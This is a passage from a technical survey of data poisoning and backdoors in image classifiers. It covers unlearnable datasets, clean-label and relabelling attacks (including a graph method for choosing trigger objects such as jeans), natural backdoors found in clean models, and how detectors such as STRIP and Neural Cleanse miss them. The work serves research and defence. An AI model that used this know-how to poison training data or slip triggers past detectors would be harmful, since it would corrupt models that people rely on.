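Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. If some do, removing the quirks of individual models will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations, which a new model cannot learn from, also fail to fool new models. One would expect this if alterations that fool different models do so because those models learn the same features.

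The reply is convincing on the main point. Engstrom and colleagues also argue that models can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, and Nakkiran's results on this are mixed. With the standard kind of change and a limit on each colour value, the new model scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible contents. With a limit on the total change, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it relied more on the non-robust features. Which features the model relied on more seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

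For backdoors, Nakkiran's result means that a pattern's effect on one model is poor evidence that the training data contained a matching feature. Nakkiran also describes a case in which the data contain no non-robust feature by any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to these images. A network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels. It then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data.

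### Mislabelled images without any alteration

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a model can learn real features from unaltered images that are all mislabelled. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, and it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. Wallace then used this network to relabel the whole training set and discarded every image it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

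Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through the labels it assigns. The first network's mistakes follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network that learns the same association will label some real frogs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues accept this account and say it agrees with their own, since the first network passes features to the second.

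They add that distillation alone cannot explain everything. In Nakkiran's dataset, the labels also matched the first network's predictions, but the new model did not come to resemble that network because the reasons for the labels did not apply to normal photographs.

Wallace's experiment suggests that mislabelled examples can still be useful for training. All 18,768 labels are wrong, and a person who checked them would delete them all, but together they contain enough information to classify half of the test set correctly.

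### Correct labels that mislead a model

Nakkiran noticed that the fixed-label experiment also works in reverse. If a model can learn what deer look like from cats altered towards "deer" and labelled "deer", then it should learn from the same images, correctly labelled "cat", to associate the faint deer features with cats. It would then classify real deer as cats.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) carried out this attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 per colour value and kept the correct labels. A network trained on these poisoned images classified 6.25% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after normal training. Random noise of the same size only lowered the accuracy to 90.52%, so the size of the change cannot explain the drop. The network trained on the poisoned images classified 99.99% of them correctly,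 but only 6.16% of their original versions.

This is an availability attack, which makes a model useless in general. Unlike a backdoor attack, it needs control over nearly all the data. When 10% of the images were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% reached by a network trained on those clean images alone.

An accuracy of 6.25% is below chance, which suggests that the network had learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this in a version where all images of one class had the same target. For example, if they had altered the dogs towards "cat", the new network classified normal cats as dogs. When they relabelled the altered images with the classes that the first network assigned to them, accuracy on normal photographs rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, because the alterations contained real features that had previously been paired with the wrong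 labels.

Fowl and colleagues tested whether the new labels had merely passed on the first network's decision rules, as in Wallace's experiment. They had the CIFAR-10 network label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on those, but it did not reach a comparable accuracy. Wallace had more success with a similar transfer on an easier task, in which a network trained on pictures of clothes that another network had labelled as handwritten digits recognised 91.04% of real digits. Labels alone can therefore convey a good deal, but they do not seem to account for the 75.69% accuracy in the CIFAR-10 case.

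Models trained on ImageNet images altered to push them away from their own class reached 36.63% accuracy, compared with 1.45% when the alteration pushed each class towards a fixed target. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the first alteration pushes images from many classes towards the same few targets. The added features would then be poor predictors of the label, so the model would not learn them.

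### The shortcut account

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, propose a simpler explanation for attacks of this kind. They subtracted the original images from the altered ones and trained a linear model, which can only compute weighted sums of pixel values, to predict the labels from the alterations alone. The model fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the training labels for four different attacks, including the one by Fowl and colleagues, compared with 49.9% when trained on normal CIFAR-10 images.

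The alterations are thus almost linearly separable, so weighted sums are enough to sort them by class. Yu and colleagues argue that a network learns this easy pattern and ignores the harder contents of the picture. Such a pattern is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Shortcuts also arise naturally, for example when a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on.

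One experiment tested the idea with separable patterns made from random numbers, without using any photographs or trained network. The researchers scaled the patterns down until people could hardly see them, then added them to the training images. A network trained on the altered images classified 13.54% of normal images correctly. These patterns cannot have contained real features of cats or airplanes, because they were made without any information about either.

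Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an attack, but one of their own experiments is evidence against this as a general rule. When neighbouring pixels in the patterns were unrelated, networks trained with the usual random cropping and flipping still did well on normal images, even though the patterns were separable before those changes. For an attack to work, the shortcut also has to survive the training procedure.

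The account also conflicts less with the findings of Fowl and colleagues than it first seems to. If an attacker alters all dogs towards "cat", the alterations will share a pattern that a linear model may be able to recognise, but that pattern can still be a real feature of cats. Separability describes how easy a pattern is to learn, whereas relabelling tests whether the pattern is true of normal images. If the alterations of Fowl and colleagues had only been arbitrary marks, relabelling the images could not have raised accuracy to 75.69%.

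### Tests of the shortcut account

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven altered versions of CIFAR-10. People call such datasets "unlearnable" because one proposed use is to protect photographs from companies that collect them for training.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first repeated the linear test on the alterations alone. Most were linearly separable, but autoregressive patterns, in which a formula computes each pixel from its neighbours, were not. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of their labels, fewer than for normal images, yet the patterns reduced a network's accuracy to 13.77%. An attack can therefore work without linear separability. A small two-layer network can still sort the patterns, so the researchers suggest that simplicity in a broader sense may matter instead.

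Next, they removed the linear patterns. They trained a linear model on the altered images, found the ten directions in pixel space that it used (one for each class), and deleted those directions from every image:

$$X_r = (I - QQ^\top)X$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ten directions. If a linear shortcut was to blame, a network trained on the remainder should recover.

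Finally, they checked whether a network trained on altered images had learned anything useful in its inner layers. They kept those layers fixed and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Doing the same with an untrained network gives 35.97% accuracy. The table shows the results for four kinds of alteration, rounded to whole percentages. The last column gives the best result from any point in training.

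| Alteration | Linear fit to the alterations alone | Accuracy after normal training | Accuracy with linear directions removed | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards another class (Fowl and colleagues) | 100% | 8% | 15% | 70% |
| Synthetic separable patterns (Yu and colleagues) | 100% | 26% | 88% | 43% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 100% | 10% | 90% | 67% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 40% | 14% | 13% | 59% |

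Removing ten directions almost eliminated the effect of the synthetic patterns and the random noise, as the shortcut account predicts, but it did little against the alterations of Fowl and colleagues. This is some evidence that those alterations are more than a simple linear mark, though not proof, because the linear model had to find the directions in complete images, where the contents of the photograph make them harder to detect.

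The 70% in the last column is only weak evidence that the alterations of Fowl and colleagues contain real features. Random noise contains none and gives almost as much, 67%, so in that case the network must have learned useful features from the photographs themselves. The course of training is more informative. With random noise and autoregressive patterns, the useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated as the network came to rely on the noise. With the alterations of Fowl and colleagues, these features kept improving until the end, as one would expect if the alterations were themselves made of useful features.

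Later work has not settled why these datasets are effective. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) calls the account of Yu and colleagues the predominant explanation, but offers another based on the loss landscape, which describes how the loss varies with the model's parameters. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on the shortcut account and creates unlearnable data using only linear classifiers.

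*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) is more critical, reporting that across existing methods, the rank correlation between linear separability and attack strength was only 0.03 when separability was measured on the alterations and 0.28 when it was measured on the altered images. A measure based on mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) reached 0.78. The low figures may partly reflect that many methods are close to 100% separable, which leaves little variation to correlate with attack strength. Still, they agree with the autoregressive counterexample. Separability is one way to make a pattern easy to learn, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the pattern will do.

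A 2026 survey, *SoK*, separates shortcuts from alterations that maximise or minimise a model's error. It defines shortcuts as patterns made without using a model's gradients. This definition is convenient for sorting methods, but it doesn't show whether a pattern would help on normal images.

### When a model leans on the trigger

The same competition between cues determines whether a clean-label backdoor works. The trigger gets more weight when the rest of the image is less predictive of the label. In the example with airplanes and cats, an airplane with a red square and the correct label has $m = 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.4$. Its influence on the next training step is 0.08, compared with 0.60 for a mislabelled cat with a square, which is why the simple clean-label attack tends to be weak. If the airplane's texture pointed to "cat", $m$ would be 0.8 and the influence would be 0.31, about four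 times as much.

Turner and colleagues made the contents of poisoned images less informative by adding random noise. A little noise strengthened the backdoor, but a lot weakened it. Their explanation is that a model can classify an image of almost pure noise with only a slight response to the trigger, which is too weak to override the contents of a normal photograph. For the trigger to work on a clear picture of a horse, the model must have learned during training to give it more weight than clear evidence in the image.

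If the trigger is on every training image of a class, the model may not learn to recognize the class without it. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model misclassified that entire class whenever the trigger was absent. Yu and colleagues got nearly the same result when they added their synthetic patterns to one class of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 2.7% on normal images of that class and 94.7% on the other nine. In a typical backdoor attack, most images of the target class have no trigger, so the model has to learn their ordinary features as well, and its accuracy on clean images stays high.

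### Which alterations hold on clean data

Ilyas and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues altered images in ways that added features that also predict the class of normal photographs. The evidence is that a new model trained with labels that match the alterations classifies normal photographs far better than chance. With the original labels, the same features do harm because the labels pair them with the wrong classes.

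The synthetic patterns, the random noise and the autoregressive patterns predict the label only in the altered training set. Researchers created them without deriving them from photographs, and could just as well have assigned the pattern for "cat" to "truck". Nakkiran's alterations, by contrast, exploit one particular network, and a new network learns nothing from them.

A typical backdoor trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a red square that has no connection to airplanes until an attacker pairs them. Poisoned images can also contain both arbitrary patterns and real features. When Turner and colleagues altered images of airplanes to make them harder to recognise, they may have added real features of other classes. They also added a trigger that has no connection to any class outside the poisoned data. Hats on cats could be either an arbitrary pattern or a real feature, depending on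 whether cats wear hats more often than other animals do in normal photographs.

Training does not distinguish these cases, because all these patterns except Nakkiran's lower the training loss. Testing a model on clean photographs can reveal that it has linked a feature to the wrong label, as it did for Fowl and colleagues. This is less useful for detecting a red square, because clean photographs do not normally contain one.

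## Ordinary image content that works as a trigger

Unlike red squares, hats, jeans and tennis balls often appear in ordinary photographs. If a classifier learns a trigger the same way it learns any other feature, objects like these should also work as triggers, and some of them should work in models that nobody has attacked.

### Hats on cats

Khaddaj and colleagues used a rendering tool called 3DB to generate pictures of hats, which they pasted onto varying numbers of ImageNet cat photographs. They left the labels unchanged, which makes this a clean-label attack. When they then pasted a hat onto a picture from another class, the model's predictions shifted towards "cat".

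ImageNet has separate classes for some hats, such as "sombrero" and "cowboy hat", so a hat should normally push the prediction towards those. The shift towards cats therefore probably comes from the altered photographs. It is hard to say how strong the shift is, because the main text gives no attack success rate for the hats. It may be weak, as simple clean-label attacks often are.

### Real objects with false labels

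In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) created backdoors by changing the labels of photographs without altering the photographs themselves. They wanted to make it easier to study physical backdoors, whose triggers are real objects in front of the camera. An earlier dataset of this kind had only ten classes and about 3,000 images, yet took months to assemble. Large public datasets already contain many photographs that show two objects together. If an attacker relabels the pictures of tables with a pencil on them from "table" to "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger for "chair".

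Their method for finding suitable objects has four steps:

1. Build a graph in which each point stands for a kind of object. A line joins two points if the objects appear together in enough images, and the weight of the line is the number of those images.
2. Look for objects that are central in the graph, since a good trigger has to appear alongside many others.
3. From the objects that share a line with the trigger, choose a set whose members rarely appear with each other. Otherwise a picture of a guitar might also contain a scarf, and the model could link the scarf to the target class. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so the researchers approximate it.
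4. Keep the correct labels on pictures of these objects without the trigger, and give the target label to pictures that contain it.

They tried four measures of centrality. One of them, betweenness centrality, is high for an object that links many others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i \ne k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between objects $j$ and $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through object $i$. Jeans score well in Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million photographs, because they appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

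Open Images has human-verified labels for the objects in each picture, 9.8 on average. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so the researchers took extra labels from another group's object-recognition model. They chose the confidence threshold by checking 20 images by hand. At that threshold, the labels for those images still included 14 wrong objects and left out 16 real ones, so the ImageNet graph is rather noisy.

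The researchers kept only triggers that could poison at least five classes, with at least 200 clean images and 50 trigger images in each. They also excluded human body parts and people, which would set off the backdoor by accident too often. The remaining triggers included jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and jeans, wheels and chairs in Open Images.

To test them, the researchers took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained its last layers on ten-class datasets in which a fifth of the images were poisoned. The table gives averages over three triggers for each collection.

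| Collection | Training data | Accuracy, clean images | Trigger images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | Not poisoned | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, step 3 left out | 58% | 63% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, all four steps | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | Not poisoned | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, step 3 left out | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, all four steps | 70% | 58% |

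Without the false labels, the trigger objects never led a model to predict the target class. Wenger and colleagues call these natural backdoors, but only the objects are natural. The association between jeans and the target class is as artificial as the one between a red square and airplanes.

The backdoors also lower accuracy on clean images, by 7 percentage points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet, which a careful customer could notice. The red square leaves it almost unchanged. They need far more poison than the 0.15% that sufficed for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. Wenger and colleagues compare their results with an earlier physical backdoor that used a bright sticker and the same share of poison, and reached 89% accuracy on clean images and 84% on trigger images. Jeans are probably harder to learn than a sticker because they vary in shape and colour and people photograph them from all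 angles, whereas a sticker looks much the same in every picture.

Existing defences did badly. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for small triggers, identified the target class in 16% of the models. Activation Clustering and STRIP, which look for unusual behaviour inside the network or in its outputs, found 9.7% and 4.0% of the poisoned data. Spectral signatures found 65%, but when the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack's accuracy fell by only 4% on average. When a fifth of the dataset was poisoned, the images this method missed made up about 7% of the original data, which is more than enough for a dirty-label attack. SentiNet, which looks for the part of an image that determines the prediction, found 56.9%, though this varied a lot between datasets.

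Despite these failures, a person could spot the poison by its false labels. Wenger and colleagues reply that nobody can check millions of images by hand. For Open Images, though, a defender with the original list of objects in each picture could find many of the false labels automatically.

### Tennis balls and antlers

Some triggers work without an attacker changing any training pictures or labels. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a tennis ball, which is also an ImageNet class. Adding one to a test picture is a small change, but it is enough to make a model predict "tennis ball". Similarly, models trained on CIFAR-10 are more likely to classify an image from another class as a deer if someone adds antlers to it, a finding that Khaddaj and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues (2019).

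In both cases the model has learned a real pattern, such as that antlers predict deer. The attacker only puts the feature in a picture where it misleads. Antlers are the better example because a frog with antlers is still a frog, so "deer" is wrong. If a picture of a dog contains a tennis ball, "tennis ball" is arguably a correct answer, and it counts as wrong only because ImageNet gives each picture a single label.

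Broader evidence comes from spurious features, which are things that often accompany a class without being part of it, as a feeder may accompany a hummingbird. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) searched for harmful ones in ImageNet and found that the spurious feature of a class can be enough on its own to make a model predict that class. These features are really in the training photographs. The effect falls a little short of a backdoor, because a trigger also has to override whatever else the picture shows, such as a clearly visible dog.

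### Defining a backdoor without an attacker

For *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched many clean models for triggers. They needed a definition of a backdoor that does not mention poisoning. Theirs has four parts: functionality, exploitability, trigger uniformity and human perception stability.

Let $f$ be the model, $L$ the loss, and $g$ a function that adds the trigger to an image $x$ with label $y$. Functionality means that the model is accurate on ordinary images:

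$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \eta$$

Exploitability means that images with the trigger end up in the target class $y_t$, and uniformity means that one and the same trigger function does this for most images of the class under attack. A single condition covers both, with the average running over images from that class (or from all classes, for a trigger that is meant to work on everything):

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] \le \tau$$

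Human perception stability means that a person, whose judgement is written as $f_h$, would still put the image in the same class:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] \le \lambda$$

The thresholds $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are small. The trigger may be easy to see, as long as it doesn't change what a person would call the picture.

Since there is no formula for human judgement, Tao and colleagues replace the last condition with a limit on how much the trigger changes the image. Depending on the type of trigger, they measure the number of altered pixels, the size of the alterations, or the change in visual style. They accept a trigger only if it changes the image no more than a planted trigger of the same type does.

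Khaddaj and colleagues define an attack by comparing models trained on clean and poisoned data. Tao and colleagues look only at the finished model, so they count a red square in a poisoned model as a backdoor, and they would also count antlers in a clean model if the antlers fooled it often enough. They call backdoors in clean models inherent backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their work, called them natural backdoors.

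### A search of 54 clean models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 20 ImageNet models from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They added 20 CIFAR-10 models from two public repositories and 14 language models. For each model, they looked for triggers of the same types that attackers had planted in earlier research. A patch trigger, for example, has the form

$$g(x) = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

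where the mask $m$ says which pixels to replace, $\delta$ contains the new colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search starts with some mask and pattern and adjusts both in small steps, much as training adjusts a model's parameters. It lowers the loss for the target class and adds a penalty that grows steeply near the size limit. For most trigger types, the researchers needed only 300 ImageNet images or 100 CIFAR-10 images to find a trigger, and then tested it on the whole test set.

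One patch changed about 22 by 22 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, just under 1% of the area. When the researchers added it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG16, a standard, unpoisoned network, assigned 93.82% of them to the target class. Random guessing would put 0.1% there. The planted patch they used for comparison covered nearly five times the area.

In total, they found 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing tools for finding planted triggers found only 24, 53 and 65 in the same models, and all of those were patches. The table shows average success rates for some of the trigger types on the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The researchers tried several target classes and used the highest success rate for each model, so the averages are higher than an attacker would get with a random target.

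| Type of trigger | Average of the highest attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Faint changes to the whole image ("invisible" attack) | 95.5% |
| Change of style, such as a sunrise look | 89.8% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Reflection, as in a window | 79.7% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The first row hardly belongs in the list, because its trigger probably fails the human part of the definition. If half of a cat picture shows an airplane, a person might well call it an airplane too. Tao and colleagues do not find the result surprising.

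The last row is more informative because attackers can plant a warping trigger, but clean models had almost no natural one. Tao and colleagues explain that such distortions do not happen in the real world, so a model does not learn to respond to them until an attacker supplies the examples. If that is right, poisoning can create a sensitivity that normal training does not.

This explanation doesn't fit all of their results, however. They also searched for a new type of trigger that changes the frequencies that make up an image. The trigger they found looks like raindrops or ripples over the picture and mostly alters fine detail. Photographs probably don't contain this exact pattern either, yet it succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, so a trigger can evidently work without resembling anything in the real world.

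Adversarial training helped, but only with a large loss of accuracy. In tests on five adversarially trained ImageNet models, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time when the training covered small changes. With the strongest training, the search found no patch within the size limit, but accuracy on clean images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model.

### Is the dataset to blame?

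Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset's composition is the main cause of natural backdoors. Their evidence is that triggers found on one model often work on others trained on the same data.

One experiment used three CIFAR-10 models with different network architectures to find four triggers, then tested these on five further models. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a style change meant to work on all classes, still redirected about half of the test images on some models.

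In another experiment, they trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training data, and made a patch for each. All three patches were mainly blue. Each patch succeeded 91.8% to 95.2% of the time on the model it was made for, and 80.9% to 96.3% of the time on the other two. The triggers therefore did not depend on which fifth of the images was missing. But this is a mild test, because two random 80% samples share most of their images. It also cannot show which images make a blue patch effective, if any particular ones do.

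The researchers then varied the training settings of one network while keeping the data the same. Smaller batches lowered the success of existing triggers by around 20%, and a different optimiser or learning schedule weakened some of them. The triggers generally still worked at least about half the time. The number of passes and the learning rate made little difference.

Architecture mattered more, as triggers made from two networks of one family usually worked well on a third member of that family and less well on other families. One patch that targeted a single class worked on nearly every network, and Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the data is the cause of the patch's effect.

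These results are compatible with their conclusion but are not direct evidence for it. They changed networks and training settings and left out random images, but they never removed a specific kind of content to see whether a trigger stopped working. For example, if blue patches work as triggers because pictures of the target class have blue backgrounds, recolouring those backgrounds and retraining should make the patches fail. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the triggers transfer because image networks have similar weaknesses whatever their training data.

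### Defences built for planted triggers

Cleaning the training data cannot remove a natural backdoor, because there are no poisoned examples to delete. Tao and colleagues therefore tested defences that inspect new inputs or repair the trained model.

STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger tends to dominate whatever is mixed with it. When set to reject 1% of clean images, it rejected more than 80% of triggered images in only 4 of 20 ImageNet models for patches that worked on every class, in one model for patches aimed at a single class, and in none for changes of style. Tao and colleagues think natural triggers use features that also occur in clean pictures, so the overlaid pictures mask them. Activation Clustering could not separate triggered images from clean ones either.

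PatchCleanser covers parts of an image with black squares and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It could guarantee the right answer for only 0.2% of the images with patches, and for none of the images with the three other trigger types in the test. The method relies on squares that hide the trigger without hiding the object, which is impossible when a trigger covers most of the picture. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, had little effect on patches. This would be expected if the triggers act through neurons that the model also uses for ordinary pictures.

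Retraining a model on triggers that the defender generates during training worked best. When the researchers did this with patches, the success rate of patch triggers on a CIFAR-10 model fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. A style-changing trigger still succeeded 73.28% of the time, down from 89.87%, so this method mainly protects against the type of trigger that the defender trains against. Natural backdoors can also make a scanner flag a clean model as poisoned, a problem that the paper on the detector EX-RAY described earlier.

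### Natural and planted triggers compared

Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI. In this programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, several teams built detectors for models with planted backdoors.

The programme's evaluators first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. Over twelve rounds of tests, which covered text as well as images, they found 126 such models among 1,730 clean ones, or about 7%. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the others. These results show where detectors raise false alarms, but the evaluators acknowledge that they do not show that the misjudged models contain natural backdoors.

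The evaluators tested for natural triggers directly in round 11, where the models classified traffic signs in front of various backgrounds. Many of the poisoned models had a small polygon on the sign as their trigger. In both clean and poisoned models, they searched for patches that caused a consistent misclassification. They put the patches in a corner of the background or on the sign, in three sizes, and repeated each search five times. The small patches on the sign covered 5–15% of its area, as the planted polygons did.

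Large patches worked well in almost all models, clean or poisoned. Small patches in the corner (16 by 16 pixels in a 256-by-256 image) typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better, succeeding more than 80% of the time in some poisoned models. Many of these turned out to be the planted trigger. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches made the model choose the same wrong class as that trigger did, and most of the recovered patches looked like the original polygon.

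When the evaluators left out patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. No small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist and can be worrying, but that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

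They also tested whether any patch would work. In the background, plain black patches and random noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, small patches showing noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Small black patches sometimes did better, but never as well as the optimised patches. So the effect depends on the pattern, not merely on covering part of the sign.

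The contrast with Tao and colleagues' 93.82% may be smaller than it seems. Their patch covered about 1% of the image, between the small and medium corner patches in TrojAI (0.4% and 1.6%). The round 11 models had defences against adversarial changes, and their images showed signs in rain and fog. Tao and colleagues also describe one especially effective patch, while the TrojAI figures are distributions over many models. Together, the results suggest that some clean models have triggers as reliable as planted ones, but that an attacker cannot count on finding one that is equally small.

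### Are these just adversarial perturbations?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify most of the images it is added to. Researchers have known about these perturbations since at least 2017, and one could object that the patches of Tao and colleagues are the same thing. If so, we would learn about the weaknesses of neural networks by searching for patches that fool a finished model, but very little about backdoors.

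Tao and colleagues answer that universal perturbations have no particular target class and alter each pixel only slightly, while their own definition also covers patches, warping and changes of style. This is mostly a difference in scope. Some universal perturbations do have a target class, as in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, one of the two works they cite on the subject. A targeted perturbation that is small enough satisfies all four parts of their definition, so the two categories overlap, as the objection claims.

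Adversarial perturbations work for different reasons, so calling a patch a perturbation does not explain why it works. Ilyas and colleagues showed that some perturbations contain real features of the target class, and Nakkiran showed that others only exploit one network. Tao and colleagues found something similar when they compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which has a very different design. They made triggers that cause a network to classify CIFAR-10 dogs as cats. The trigger generated from the transformer contained recognisable features of the target class and succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet. The trigger generated from the ResNet looked like random pixels, and triggers of this kind rarely worked on the transformer.

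The definition of support gives a stricter test of whether a trigger is a feature of the dataset. Hats, antlers and tennis balls have a support because some training photographs contain them. A researcher can count those photographs, remove some, retrain, and measure how the model's response changes. The 22-by-22 patch presumably appears in no ImageNet photograph. If so, its support is empty and its feature strength is undefined, because there are no examples to add or remove. The patch may resemble something common in pictures of the target class, but Tao and colleagues do not identify what that is.

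The 93.82% therefore shows that an attacker can fool a clean model with a small patch, but not that the training data contained a natural trigger. The same is true of the ripple pattern and the TrojAI patches. The trigger from the transformer is better evidence for a learned feature, because it looks like the target class and works on a different kind of network. For antlers and the spurious features in ImageNet, we know what the model has learned and can point to it in the photographs.

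### Patterns computed from the dataset

One way around the objection is to look for triggers in the data and use a model only at the end. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski did this with ImageNet in *Statistical Adversaries* (2026). They searched for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. With 1,000 classes and many candidate patterns, some are bound to match a label by accident, so they used statistical controls to discard those that could be due to chance. Then they tested whether the remaining patterns changed the predictions of trained models.

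The patterns shifted predictions in a predictable way and were more specific to their target than ordinary image damage such as blur or noise. They also worked on networks with different architectures, so a quirk of one network cannot explain the result. Mandal and colleagues point out that earlier attacks used a trained model to find their directions, while theirs come from the statistics of the dataset.

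The effect is weaker than in the other studies, though. The target class moves up the model's ranking, often into the top few, but does not consistently come first. Most of these patterns would therefore fail Tao and colleagues' second condition, that the model assign most images to the target class. The patterns come from real regularities in the training data, but these are usually too weak to override the rest of the image.

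Reese and colleagues also studied natural vulnerabilities that come from the data. In their example, a model learns to associate soccer fields with schools because schools often have them and military bases rarely do. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

To look for weaknesses of this kind, the TrojAI evaluators trained a vision transformer on a dataset of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then asked whether its error rate within one category depended on circumstances that do not change what the picture shows, such as cloud cover, location, month and time of day. If the model misclassifies a share $p$ of $n$ images taken under one condition and a share $p'$ of $n'$ images taken under another, the score is

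$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate over both groups together. A score beyond 2 or −2 would usually count as significant. For military facilities, the evaluators found a score of −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others, and −15.5 for one range of longitudes.

Scores this large are not due to chance, even though the evaluators picked the most extreme result from many possible time windows. But the score also grows with the number of images, so it does not measure how much the error rate changes. The method assumes that the circumstances are independent of each other and of the category. This is doubtful, because the hour when a satellite passes overhead can depend on location, and military bases in different regions may look different.

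The evaluators measured the model's error rate under each condition, counting any wrong class as an error, so their scores do not link a trigger to a particular target class. An attacker also cannot move a base to another longitude. An attacker could use a soccer field as a trigger, but the evaluators did not test whether adding one to a picture of a base changes the model's prediction.

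## Measuring how strongly a feature acts by retraining

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect on a model is to change how many training examples contain it and retrain. Suppose one training set contains 250 images with a red square and another contains 251. If models trained on the second set give "airplane" a higher score for an image of a frog with a red square, the extra example has strengthened the trigger. The same test works for features such as hats or antlers, and the result does not depend on whether an attacker added them.

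This comparison needs more than two models because training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, and this randomness can easily affect the result more than a single image does. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore average over many models.

### The output function and the strength

They measure a model's response to an example by its margin. A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit. For an example $z = (x, y)$ and a model trained on the set $S'$, the margin is

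$$f(z; S') = \text{logit}_y(x) - \max_{c \ne y} \text{logit}_c(x)$$

The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label $y$, and larger when the model prefers that label more strongly. A frog with a red square has the label "airplane", so a large margin on it means that the backdoor works. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) developed the method that Khaddaj and colleagues build on. They did not just record whether the model was right, because that would ignore how confident it was, and because a value that can only be 0 or 1 suits a linear fit badly.

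The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ such examples:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

To estimate it, one takes each example $z$ in the support, finds the models whose training sets had $k$ examples with the feature but did not include $z$, and averages their margins on $z$. One then averages these results over the support.

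The tested example has to stay out of training because networks can memorise single images, as Nakkiran's did with mislabelled ones. If a model was trained on a particular image of a frog with a square, a large margin on that image may only mean that the model memorised it. Leaving the image out ensures that the margin comes from what the model learned from other images.

The strength is the gain from one more example:

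$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

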